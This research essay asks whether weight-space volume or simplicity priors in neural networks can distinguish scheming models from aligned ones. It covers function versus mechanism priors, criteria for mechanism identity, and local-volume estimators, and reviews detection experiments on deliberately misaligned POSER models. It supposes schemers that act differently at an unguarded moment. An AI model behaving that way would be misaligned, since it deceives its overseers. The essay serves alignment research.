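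In a transformer language model, the attention layers raise complexity by multiplying internal values together, while normalisation and residual connections lower it. Teney and colleagues gave untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 one random token (a word or piece of a word) and had each generate 100 more. The sequences were fairly simple on average, and changing the type of unit made them simpler or more complex.

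One of their experiments shows that the prior can affect which of two rules a network learns when both fit the training data. Each image had a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks with a strong bias towards simple functions relied on the colour. Scaling up the values fed into tanh, Gaussian or sine units weakened that bias, and the networks were best at using the digit at an intermediate setting. As with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, the data didn't determine which rule the networks would use, and here that depended on the scaling, a design decision unrelated to the data.

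A follow-up paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used an algorithm to design the units for each task. For image classification, the algorithm found little improvement over ReLUs. For predicting numerical values and for data in tables, it found units that favoured more complex functions and gave higher accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, some networks with the same level of complexity differed in accuracy, so a single complexity score does not capture everything about a prior, even a prior over functions.

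### Functions recorded on a finite list of inputs

In all these experiments, a "function" is a record of a network's outputs on a finite list of inputs. For the Boolean network, the list contains all 128 allowed combinations, so the record is complete, although the network would also accept inputs such as 0.5 that the experiment leaves out. For images, the list is a tiny sample of the possible inputs. Mingard and colleagues define a function by the labels a network gives to the images in the training and test sets, and they used 1,000 images to measure the prior for handwritten digits. Two networks that agree on those images count as computing the same function, even if they label other images differently.

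If D is the list and h is a record of outputs on it, what the experimenters estimate is

$$P_D(h) = \sum_{f\,:\,f = h \text{ on } D} P(f),$$

where the sum covers every complete function that agrees with h on D. Suppose an aligned model and a schemer differ only on an input that signals an unguarded moment, and that this input is not on the list. Both then add to the same $P_D(h)$, and no measurement of $P_D(h)$, however precise, can show how much comes from each. When D is the training set, all training-equivalent models fall under one record.

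The prior over complete functions does distinguish these two models. But for a network that takes images or text, nobody can list all the inputs, and any particular set of outputs on more than a few of them occurs too rarely among random weights to estimate its probability by counting.

### From functions to mechanisms

Even a perfectly known prior over complete functions would leave mechanisms unranked. Suppose we have some rule that assigns each weight setting to exactly one mechanism. Each mechanism computes one function, so the part of weight space that computes f splits into separate pieces, one for each mechanism m that computes it. Adding up the pieces gives

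$$P(f) = \sum_m P(f, m) = \sum_{m \text{ computes } f} P(m).$$

The second step holds because P(f, m) equals P(m) if m computes f and is zero otherwise. Among draws that compute f, the share that use m is

$$P(m \mid f) = \frac{P(m)}{P(f)}.$$

The experiments estimate P(f), the total probability of all the mechanisms that compute f, which could be divided among them in any way. One mechanism could account for 99% of the total, or a million mechanisms could account for a millionth each. A ranking of functions by P(f) therefore doesn't determine P(m | f) or a ranking of mechanisms.

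In an invented example, 1,000 out of a million random draws compute the function f, each by a different mechanism. Another 10 compute the function g, all by the same mechanism. We treat the observed frequencies as exact probabilities.

| | Function f | Function g |
|---|---|---|
| Draws that compute it | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mechanisms | 1,000 | 1 |
| Draws per mechanism | 1 | 10 |
| P(function) | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
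| P(each mechanism) | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Share of the function's draws per mechanism | 0.1% | 100% |

The function f is 100 times as common as g, but the most common single mechanism computes g and is 10 times as common as any mechanism that computes f. So f is the better prediction of the network's behaviour, but this doesn't imply that the most common mechanism computes f, or that the network probably computes f in some particular way.

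The function prior does put some limits on mechanisms. No mechanism can be more probable than the function it computes, so a very rare function can't have a common mechanism. If f has N mechanisms, the most common of them has a probability of at least P(f)/N. It is therefore more probable than every mechanism for g whenever N is smaller than P(f)/P(g). In the example, N is 1,000 and the ratio is only 100, so this guarantee does not apply. Using it for a real network would require knowing how many mechanisms compute f.

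If each program counts as a mechanism, the gap between functions and mechanisms would be much narrower on a universal computer. The shortest program for x has probability $2^{-K(x)}$, and by Levin's theorem the total probability of x is at most $2^{-K(x)+c}$ for some constant c. The shortest program therefore accounts for at least $2^{-c}$ of the probability of x, however complex x is. So a random program that computes a simple function would have a fair chance of being the simplest program for it, at least if c is small. The simplicity argument for scheming requires roughly this premise, but the theorem does not guarantee it for the weights of a neural network.

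Mingard's clause-testing network lets us count mechanisms directly, because each weight setting corresponds to one logical formula if we ignore the order of the clauses. The smallest interesting case has two inputs and two hidden units. Each of the four first-layer weights has three possible values and the overall sign has two, which gives $2 \times 3^4 = 162$ settings. Counting by hand, 18 of these compute "input 1 is on" and 4 compute "exactly one input is on", so the first function is 4.5 times as probable as the second. If each formula counts as a mechanism, the first function has ten mechanisms and the second has two. The first function is more probable only because more formulas compute it. The most common mechanisms for the two functions are equally probable, with two settings each, one for each order of the clauses.

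The tie depends on what counts as a mechanism. One formula for "input 1 is on" is "input 1 is on, or both inputs are on", where the second clause is redundant. Counting formulas that differ only by such redundant clauses as one mechanism breaks the tie without changing the weights or the functions. "Input 1 is on" then has a mechanism with seven settings, while no mechanism for "exactly one input is on" has more than two.

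## When two networks count as having the same mechanism

In Mingard's small network, merging formulas that differed only by a redundant clause broke a tie between two mechanisms. Any prior over mechanisms needs a rule like this for grouping weight settings, and several exist. A good rule should separate a lookup table from a general procedure, and group two copies of one algorithm that use different units.

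Three hypothetical networks each take three digits and return the last digit of their sum, so 5, 5 and 4 give 4. The "table" has 1,000 hidden units, one for each possible input, and each input switches on its own unit, which points to a stored answer. The "adder" first works out the last digit of the sum of the first two numbers. It keeps this partial sum in one set of units and the third number in another, and later layers add them. The "blended adder" does the same, but it spreads the partial sum and the third number over all the units in the layer as weighted mixtures, which the next layer separates. All three networks compute the same function, but most people would say that the two adders share a mechanism and the table has a different one.

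### Weights, functions and small changes

The strictest plausible rule says that two weight settings have the same mechanism only if reordering the units turns one into the other. Under this rule, even the two adders have different mechanisms. Every mechanism would also have probability zero, so mechanisms couldn't be ranked by probability. A layer of 40 units can be reordered in 40! (about $8 \times 10^{47}$) ways, but a finite set of points in a continuous weight space has zero volume.

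Grouping networks by their function has the opposite fault. All three networks fall into one group. Every function has exactly one mechanism, so the prior over mechanisms is the same as the prior over functions.

We can also compare how networks respond to small changes. Altering one stored answer in the table affects only one of the 1,000 questions, whereas altering how the adder computes partial sums affects many. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, measures this contrast with "implementation charts", which specify the small changes to consider. The choice of changes matters. In the earlier two-weight network, small changes δa and δb alter the slope by about b·δa + a·δb, so a change of a given total size can move the slope about 1.46 times as far at a = 2, b = ½ as at a = b = 1. If any difference in the response to raw weight changes counted, even these two versions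 would have different mechanisms.

### Swapping internal values

Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, often compare a network with a causal model, which lists intermediate quantities and gives a rule for how each depends on earlier ones. For the adder, the model is "find the partial sum, then add the third number". To test it, they run the network on a base question, such as 5, 5, 4, and on a donor question, such as 1, 2, 7. They then copy the donor's partial sum, 3, into the base run. If the network works as the model describes, it should answer 3 + 4 = 7. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

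The table fails this test. After any swap of hidden units, the only units that can be on are the base question's and the donor's. Their stored answers are 4 and 0, so no swap produces the answer 7. The adder passes. The blended adder fails if one can swap only whole units, because no set of units holds the partial sum and nothing else. It passes if one first undoes the mixing with a linear map, which replaces the units' values with weighted sums of them.

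No linear map can make the table pass every swap. The table's score for each answer is a weighted sum of its hidden values, so after a linear swap it is the donor's contribution plus the base's. If we average over questions with the same partial sum s or the same third number c, the score for answer k becomes $F_k(s) + G_k(c)$. To pass, the answer s + c would have to beat s + c + 1 for all 100 combinations of s and c (with 9 + 1 wrapping round to 0). But

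$$\sum_{s,c}\left[F_{s+c}(s)+G_{s+c}(c)\right]=\sum_{s,c}\left[F_{s+c+1}(s)+G_{s+c+1}(c)\right],$$

because each side contains every $F_k(s)$ and every $G_k(c)$ exactly once. The right answers therefore cannot always win.

A more complicated map can make the table pass. One such map turns the table's state for the question (a, b, c) into the triple (a + b, a, c), keeping only last digits. The base question becomes (0, 5, 4). Swapping in the donor's partial sum gives (3, 5, 4), which translates back to the question (5, 8, 4), whose stored answer is 7. The same method works for every swap, although the map does the addition and the table never adds anything.

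Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this result. If the maps can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof relies on certain assumptions, such as that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart. They also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. Complex maps reached essentially perfect interchange accuracy even on untrained models, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model.

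The theorem does not guarantee that one can learn the right map from limited data, and in another task one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy even with the complex maps. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the problem, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues point to strong evidence that they sometimes don't.

| Rule for "same mechanism" | Table and adder | Adder and blended adder |
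|---|---|---|
| Same weights after reordering units | Different | Different |
| Same function | Same | Same |
| Same response to small changes | Different | Depends on the changes |
| Same causal model, swapping whole units | Different | Different |
| Same causal model, linear maps | Different | Same |
| Same causal model, any map | Same | Same |

### Why one rule will not serve every purpose

Linear maps give the expected answers here, but we chose them to make the answers obvious. Blass and colleagues collected cases where the answer is not obvious. One is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version divides one number by the other and keeps the remainder, while Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but the subtraction version is slower, and a child who cannot divide could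 carry it out.

The answer can also depend on the level of description. On a very simple computer that writes numbers as tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so both versions could become the same program. The answer depends on the purpose too. Someone programming phones might count two programs as different algorithms because one uses much more memory, while someone programming large computers might not.

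Even for one person with one purpose, it can be unclear whether two programs run the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues describe a decision tree with 63 yes/no questions, in which each run follows one path and asks six of them. Another program asks all 63 questions at once and looks up the result in a table with $2^{63}$ entries. Most people would call these different algorithms. But a series of programs connects them. The k-th program asks the first k questions at once, uses a table with $2^k$ entries, and follows the tree from there. Moving from k to k + 1 seems to change only the bookkeeping. But if each program runs the same algorithm as the next, then the original tree and the full table also run the same algorithm.

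A definition can end the argument by convention. For example, *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces. Under this definition, two differently written programs that return a true-or-false value unchanged express the same algorithm. Someone measuring the volume of "table" mechanisms would also need a convention, because moving the boundary from k = 20 to k = 21 would move some weight settings from one mechanism to another, and nothing about the networks determines where the boundary should go.

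### Whether a network runs a definite algorithm

Belrose went further and denied that there is a determinate fact about which algorithm a network runs. The view she rejected treats an algorithm as something like a Turing machine or a logical circuit, distinct from the network itself. If she is right, we cannot find out how probable each algorithm is by learning more about weight space.

Philosophers have a related worry about when a network implements an algorithm. Morrison (2024) explains in *Algorithms for Neural Networks* that, on the standard view, a network implements an algorithm if it has parts corresponding to the algorithm's steps. Researchers have found few such parts, and some have concluded that networks do not implement algorithms at all. Morrison proposes a different account of implementation.

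Even when researchers find matching parts, several explanations can fit one network. Some methods first find a circuit, a subset of the network's components that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. Others start from a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that neither approach yields a unique explanation, because one circuit can match several algorithms and vice versa.

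For example, suppose a network with two hidden units outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. One hidden unit comes on if at least one input is on, the other comes on if both are, and the output is 1 when only the first of these units is on. Two descriptions of this network pass their own swap tests. In one, the network performs two logical tests and combines the results. In the other, it counts the active inputs and checks whether the count is one, with the two hidden units together recording whether the count is 0, 1 or 2.

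An opponent of Belrose could reply that these are two descriptions of one mechanism, because "at least one" and "at least two" are a way of writing a count in tally marks. This reply is plausible here, but it fails when the descriptions conflict, as when a complex map makes the table look like an adder. The opponent then needs to say which maps are legitimate, and which algorithm a network runs is determinate only relative to that choice.

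An opponent could accept this relativity and argue that it does little harm. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one can establish after fixing the quantity to measure, the threshold and the permitted interventions. In one example, two small systems have identical input–output behaviour at a given time delay, so they cannot be distinguished by any amount of input–output data at that delay. But recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct system after about 17 trials.

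They then tested language models with 0.4 billion to 7.6 billion weights. A typical claim was that at most two attention heads, the components that move information between words, are enough to carry a model's answer. They swapped the heads' outputs between prompts and counted how often the answer changed accordingly. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, with between 32 and about 45,000 swaps each, using a statistical test that limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%.

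These results make it hard to argue that all claims about mechanisms are indeterminate, though Belrose's objection was narrower. Several different pairs of heads can each be enough, so confirming that some pair is enough does not identify the algorithm the model runs. The number of heads needed also depends on the threshold and can vary between models that differ only in their random seed.

The series of programs between the tree and the table does not settle the question in Belrose's favor either. Some men are clearly bald, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. The argument for scheming requires a way to tell schemers from aligned models, not a complete catalogue of algorithms. Two networks could both clearly be schemers even if nobody can say whether they run the same algorithm.

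### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva developed a method for checking whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make a variant of network 1 by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour in the task, then check whether the variant's internal values are closer to those of network 1 or network 2. They measure closeness by how well a linear map converts one set of values into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer about half the time. They repeat this with variants of both networks and calculate a score, which is 1 if the comparison cannot distinguish the networks and 0 if every variant is closer to the network it was made from.

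They tried this first on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count, then turned them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 for pairs from different sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs from a sorting program and a counting program.

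They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on naming the recipient, a task for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. However, to make the variants, they used the earlier researchers' circuits to identify which parts they could safely alter. The method therefore still requires locating the algorithm, though not describing it. A score of 0.43 also doesn't settle whether two ways of sorting are one mechanism or two, as Blass and colleagues would expect. Sun and Toneva say that sameness has to be relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because without one the definition of equivalence gives pathological results.

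### Algorithmic cores

Independently trained networks might share something that does not depend on such choices. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for it in three small transformers trained from different seeds. They learned to predict a sequence that moves at random between four states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Schiffman found a three-dimensional "core" in each network's 64-dimensional main internal layer. The core was enough to preserve the network's accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance.

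The three networks' weights were almost unrelated, and their cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But after a linear change of coordinates, the cores' values had a correlation of about 0.99. The cores seem to run the same algorithm using different units, so they would count as the same mechanism if we group them by whether a linear map relates them.

This agreement may not tell us much about mechanisms beyond what the function already implies. The process has four states, so an ideal predictor makes only four different predictions, and these span at most three dimensions after we subtract their average. Any accurate network needs to distinguish the four cases somewhere, so we might expect three networks with the same function to have similar cores.

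In a second task, addition that wraps round at 53, all three networks learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and to add by rotating. This task left them more freedom, because one rotation would have been enough and 26 are available, and they used different sets of rotations. When training continued for ten times as long with a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions and used almost all of the available rotations. The networks share one mechanism throughout if "adds by rotating" is enough to define it. If the set of rotations also matters, the three networks have different mechanisms, and each mechanism changes during the longer training even though the network still solves the same task.

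Schiffman also studied six language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5. In each, a single direction in the internal values controlled whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. Values along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between models in the GPT-2 family and at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. To name the recipient, the models used cores at two places in the sentence, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. On average, a linear rule linking the two cores in one model predicted 60% of another model's response to a swap, compared with 77% for the other model's own rule.

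That is a lot of shared structure on the same task where Sun and Toneva found that GPT-2 and Pythia differ. The results don't contradict each other, since Schiffman did not test Pythia and was looking for what the models have in common. But two networks could share a core and still differ in their circuits, so a shared core doesn't show that they have the same mechanism in every useful sense.

### What a comparison of volumes has to specify

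We can now say what it would take for "mechanism A has more volume than mechanism B" to be true or false. Suppose A and B are causal models. Let Φ be the set of permitted maps, I the set of swaps to test, and τ the accuracy a network must reach to count. Using the probability density p(w) over weights as before, the volume of A is

$$V(A)=\int \mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\mathrm{acc}_I(w,A,\phi)\ge\tau\right]p(w)\,dw,$$

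where acc is the interchange accuracy. To compare mechanisms for one function, we include only the weight settings that compute it. Someone who groups networks by their response to small changes would have to specify the changes and a tolerance instead.

Each choice can change the result. If Φ contains every possible map, then under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues both A and B match every network that solves the task, so their volumes are equal. The level of detail can also change which mechanism is most common. Suppose 1,000 random draws compute the three-digit sum, of which 400 are tables and 600 are adders. Of the adders, 200 start with the first two numbers, 200 with the last two, and 200 with the first and third. If adders that use different orders count as different mechanisms, the table is the most common, with twice as many draws as any kind of adder, but if they count as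 the same mechanism, adding is 1.5 times as common as using the table.

A network can also match both A and B, as the two-unit network matched both of its descriptions. The previous section's formula for dividing P(f) among mechanisms assumes that each weight setting has exactly one mechanism. Without a rule for assigning such networks to a single mechanism, the volumes of the mechanisms can add up to more than P(f).

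Finally, A and B need to be described in equal detail. Otherwise, one can count as simpler only because its description is less specific, as in Carlsmith's murder example. "Adds the numbers in some order" has at least as much volume as "adds the first two numbers first" because it includes that case. The same problem arises when comparing models that have some long-term goal or other with models that have one particular goal.

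## The volume of weight space around one trained network

To compare the volumes of two mechanisms, researchers first have to decide which networks have which mechanism. Another approach avoids this decision by starting with one trained network and measuring how much of the surrounding weight space holds networks that behave the same way. Researchers can estimate this volume for networks with millions of weights without knowing how those networks work.

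### Global and local volume

The global volume of a function is its prior P(f), which includes every network that computes the function, whatever its mechanism. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that two networks with spare units can compute exactly the same function but differ almost completely in which inputs have similar internal representations.

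Some global measures also pool different functions. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how many weight settings give each pair of training and test accuracies. They counted networks with the same pair together, even if the networks got different images wrong. They used small image classifiers in which every weight is 1 or −1. The smallest has 75,958 weights, which gives $2^{75{,}958}$ settings. That is too many to check individually, so they explored the settings with a random walk. Each step raises the estimated count for the current pair of accuracies, and the walk tends to avoid pairs with high estimates. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates give the relative counts.

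The local volume of a network is the share of weight space taken up by the connected region around it in which behaviour stays nearly the same. If two mechanisms for the same function lie in different parts of weight space, the regions around them could differ in size. The mechanisms could then be ranked by local volume, but not by P(f), which is the same for both.

A "share" of weight space only makes sense if the total volume is finite, which ordinary volume does not guarantee. In the earlier two-weight network, which outputs a·b·x, the settings with a·b = 1 form a curve that runs off to infinity, and the band of settings where a·b is within 0.01 of 1 has infinite area. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) treat this problem in general. They weight the settings by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, make it ever wider, and compare how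 fast the volumes of different functions grow. The resulting relative volumes can depend on the choice of a Gaussian. In the two-weight network, all slopes other than zero have the same relative volume. If each weight is replaced by a square table of weights, the relative volume is larger for functions that nearly ignore some directions in the input.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure volume using a fixed Gaussian, the distribution of a network's random starting weights. The local volume is therefore the probability that random starting weights fall in the trained network's neighbourhood.

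### Measuring the neighbourhood

Their method needs a cost that says how far a nearby network's behaviour has moved, and a tolerance for that cost. One option is the loss on a set of examples. The neighbourhood then contains nearby networks that perform well, though they may make different predictions from the original. Scherlis and Belrose mostly use a stricter cost, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two networks' output probabilities directly. For an original network with weights w and a nearby one with weights w′, the cost is

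$$C(w') = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_w(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_{w'}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over inputs x from some dataset. It is zero when the two networks give identical probabilities, and it needs no correct answers. The unit is the nat. If the original gives two words a probability of 50% each and the nearby network gives them 57% and 43%, the divergence is about 0.01 nats.

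The neighbourhood is defined using only the inputs in the dataset, so two networks in it could behave quite differently on other inputs. Its size also depends on the choice of dataset. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), random changes to the weights of the language model Qwen2.5-7B left its safety benchmark score unchanged up to a size of 0.0010, and its mathematics benchmark score unchanged up to 0.0015.

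The neighbourhood is star-shaped. A point belongs to it only if the cost stays below the tolerance along the whole straight line from the original network to that point. One can therefore measure the neighbourhood by its radius in different directions. The estimator picks a random direction u, moves the weights along it, and searches for the distance r(u) at which the cost reaches the tolerance. For a network with n weights, the ordinary volume of the neighbourhood S is

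$$\mathrm{vol}(S) = V_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[r(u)^n\right],$$

where $V_n$ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. For the Gaussian version, one adds up the Gaussian density along each line instead of taking the n-th power of the radius. This keeps the result finite even when some direction has no effect on behaviour at all. In a dataset of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value.

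The two-weight network shows the effect of measuring along straight lines. Suppose we allow the slope to change by at most 0.01. Starting from a = b = 1, we can move only about 0.007 if we raise both weights equally, but about 0.14 if we raise one and lower the other by the same amount. Beyond that distance, the band of good settings curves away from the line, so the neighbourhood is finite even though the band is infinite.

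At a = 2, b = ½ the neighbourhood is twice as long in one direction and half as long in the other, so its area is the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) gives a similar example of a star-shaped volume that rescaling doesn't change. But under a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the local volume at (2, ½) is only about a third as large, because the point is farther from the centre. So a difference in local volume, like a difference in response to training, doesn't show that two networks have different mechanisms.

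### Why random directions miss most of the volume

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam et al., 2019) introduced this way of estimating volume, with the loss as the cost function. Volume scales with the n-th power of the radius, so a tiny change in radius greatly changes the volume. In a network with 3.4 million weights, increasing every radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about $10^{14{,}700}$.

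This also makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a half-width of 1 along 500 axes and 10 along the other 500. Its volume is $10^{500}$ times that of the unit ball. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the narrow ones limit the distance to the boundary, so the radius is nearly always close to 1.4. This gives an estimate of about $1.4^{1000}$, or $10^{148}$, unit balls, which is too small by a factor of about $10^{352}$.

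The formula is still correct on average, because very rare directions that point almost entirely along the wide axes have huge values of $r^n$ and supply the missing volume. But a few thousand random draws will not include any of these directions. Scherlis and Belrose found that the largest sample almost entirely determined the estimate, even in a network with a few thousand weights.

They correct for this by drawing flat directions more often and compensating for it in the calculation, a technique called importance sampling. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, the preconditioner, to get v = Pu. If P leaves volumes unchanged (its determinant is 1), then

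$$\mathrm{vol}(S) = V_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{r(v/|v|)^n}{|v|^n}\right].$$

For the ellipsoid, the best P scales each axis in proportion to its width. Every sample then gives the exact volume.

Nobody knows the shape of a real neighbourhood in advance, so P has to come from a guess that takes little compute. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. A weight with a small average probably affects the output little, so Scherlis and Belrose stretch the directions along such weights. In a network with 4,810 weights, this raised the estimate substantially. Using the full matrix of second derivatives, which should describe the shape better, hardly helped. They found this surprising and suggest that the matrix's flattest directions may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the neighbourhood.

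The estimates are never negative and average out to the true volume, so the probability of getting one at least $10^m$ times too large is at most $10^{-m}$. Overestimates by 100 orders of magnitude are practically impossible, but underestimates by thousands or millions of orders are normal, so the largest estimate is almost certainly the most accurate. Scherlis and Belrose also report the uncorrected estimates because a given preconditioner might suit one network better than another. They don't know how far even the corrected estimates fall short of the true volume.

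### Volume as description length

A local volume can be converted into bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver both know the distribution of starting weights. If the trained network's neighbourhood has probability $2^{-k}$ under that distribution, the sender needs about k bits to identify it to the receiver. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the negative logarithm of local volume as the network's description length, so a smaller volume means greater complexity.

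The volume of weight space around a trained network measures how much information is needed to specify weights precisely enough to reproduce some behaviour, whereas Hubinger's argument uses code length. In Carlsmith's terms, this is trivial simplicity, because "complex" here only means improbable under random weights.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of about

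$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6 \times 10^8}}$$

that random starting weights would land within 0.01 nats of the trained model. They compare this to guessing one particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row. They measured the divergence on 20 passages of text, with 10,926 tokens in total.

This converts to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. A computer can store each weight in 32 bits, so the whole file takes only about 1 billion bits. The estimate therefore can't be the length of the model's shortest description. The true volume may be much larger than estimated, or the distribution of starting weights may be an inefficient code for weights that training has moved far from their starting values.

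The volume fell throughout training. For Pythia, it dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly. By this measure, the model became more complex as it learned.

### The poisoned network

The experiment closest to a comparison of training-equivalent models uses a method from Huang and colleagues. They trained one network normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. If $D_t$ is the ordinary training set, $D_p$ the poison set and β the weight given to poisoning, the poisoned network minimises

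$$L(w) = \frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t} -\ln p_w(y \mid x) + \frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} -\ln\left[1-p_w(y \mid x)\right].$$

The second term is small when the network gives the correct label a low probability. On photographs of house numbers, both networks classified every training image correctly, but the normal one reached 97.1% accuracy on new images and the poisoned one 28.2%. Huang and colleagues estimated that the neighbourhoods of good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones.

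Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison with their KL version on ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller local volume, with or without the preconditioner, but it had the larger one for much of training. They suggest that poisoning at first slowed learning in general, which kept the volume high. The order reversed after around 30,000 steps, when the network's performance on the poison set and on other held-out images began to diverge sharply.

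They measured these volumes on 1,024 held-out images, where the two networks perform differently, and on the clean part of the training data, where the networks behave alike. The poisoned network had the smaller volume in both cases. The measure could distinguish the networks even where their outputs did not, because it also uses the outputs of nearby networks. Two networks can produce the same output and still differ in how easily a small change in their weights would alter it.

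A function prior measured on the same images could not provide this kind of information. But the two networks compute different functions, since one fails on images where the other succeeds. Their difference in volume may reflect the extra work of getting those images wrong, so it doesn't show whether local volume can rank two mechanisms for the same function. One could test that by training networks that compute the same function through different known mechanisms, such as the table and the adder, and comparing their local volumes. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Scherlis and Belrose did this.

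### Good solutions with small volumes

Later experiments make it harder to read a small volume as a sign that something is wrong. Fan and colleagues confirmed that poisoning usually shrinks the neighbourhood, even when the added images make up only about 3% of the training data. They then compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. In one test, they measured the volumes of networks trained on 60 handwritten digits and networks trained on 60,000, using the same 60 digits for both. The networks trained on 60,000 had smaller volumes but classified about 98% of new digits correctly, compared with about 68% for the others.

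A network that has learned to handle more cases has a smaller volume of weight space around it, whether what it learned from the extra cases is useful or harmful. Training on poisoned examples shrank the volume more than training on the same number of correct ones. But someone with only a single network and its volume couldn't tell which kind of learning had taken place.

Fan and colleagues also followed a network as it learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at 97. Such networks often show "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer new questions correctly only much later. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, accuracy on new questions rose sharply, and the volume steadily fell. Earlier research that they cite suggests that such networks first memorise the answers, then gradually build a procedure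 that uses the problem's cyclic structure. Compression experiments by DeMoss and colleagues indicate that the network's Kolmogorov complexity decreases during this process.

If this is what happened, the general procedure has the shorter code but the smaller local volume, which would count against the assumption that simple mechanisms take up more of weight space. Scherlis and Belrose had instead expected that volume might sometimes rise when a network consolidates what it has learned. The evidence has weaknesses, though. Fan and colleagues used the loss version without a preconditioner, and in this task the volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between networks trained on different amounts of data. The memorising and general networks also compute different functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mechanism.

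Researchers at EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed the estimator, used it to try to reproduce the finding of Teney and colleagues that larger weights and extra layers can make untrained networks compute more complex functions. They varied depth, unit type and weight size, using 100 random seeds per design. Networks with larger weights or more layers did not have smaller local volumes. When the researchers trained the networks on modular addition, designs with similar volumes learned differently. One possible explanation is that local volume and the compressibility of a network's outputs measure different kinds of simplicity, so evidence about one need not apply to the other.

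A second follow-up from EleutherAI used language models that had been deliberately misaligned for a benchmark called POSER. The researchers expected misaligned models to be more sensitive to small changes in their weights, and so to have smaller local volumes. On average, the misaligned models were slightly less sensitive than the aligned ones, and the measure separated the two groups poorly. Adding noise to the activations, as in the original POSER work, did separate them. The researchers also tried to detect unusual inputs by computing a local volume for each input. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.38, while the best alternative scored 0.76. After these results, the researchers had no plans to continue this line of research.

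### One mechanism in many places

Even a perfect estimate of local volume would cover only one neighbourhood, and the same mechanism can occupy many. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys how this happens. One way is by reordering units, and a layer of 1,000 units has about $10^{2{,}568}$ orderings. Those 2,568 orders of magnitude are few compared with the 360 million in the Pythia estimate, but they could easily matter when comparing two mechanisms whose volumes are close.

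If both mechanisms have the same number of copies, the copies don't affect the comparison, but otherwise they can reverse it. Suppose mechanism A occupies one region with probability $10^{-100}$, while mechanism B occupies $10^{30}$ separate regions with probability $10^{-120}$ each. A network that uses A has $10^{20}$ times the local volume of one that uses B. But B has a total probability of $10^{-90}$, so random weights are $10^{10}$ times as likely to use B as A. Fan and colleagues also point out that, for solutions in general, many small regions can together have more volume than a large one.

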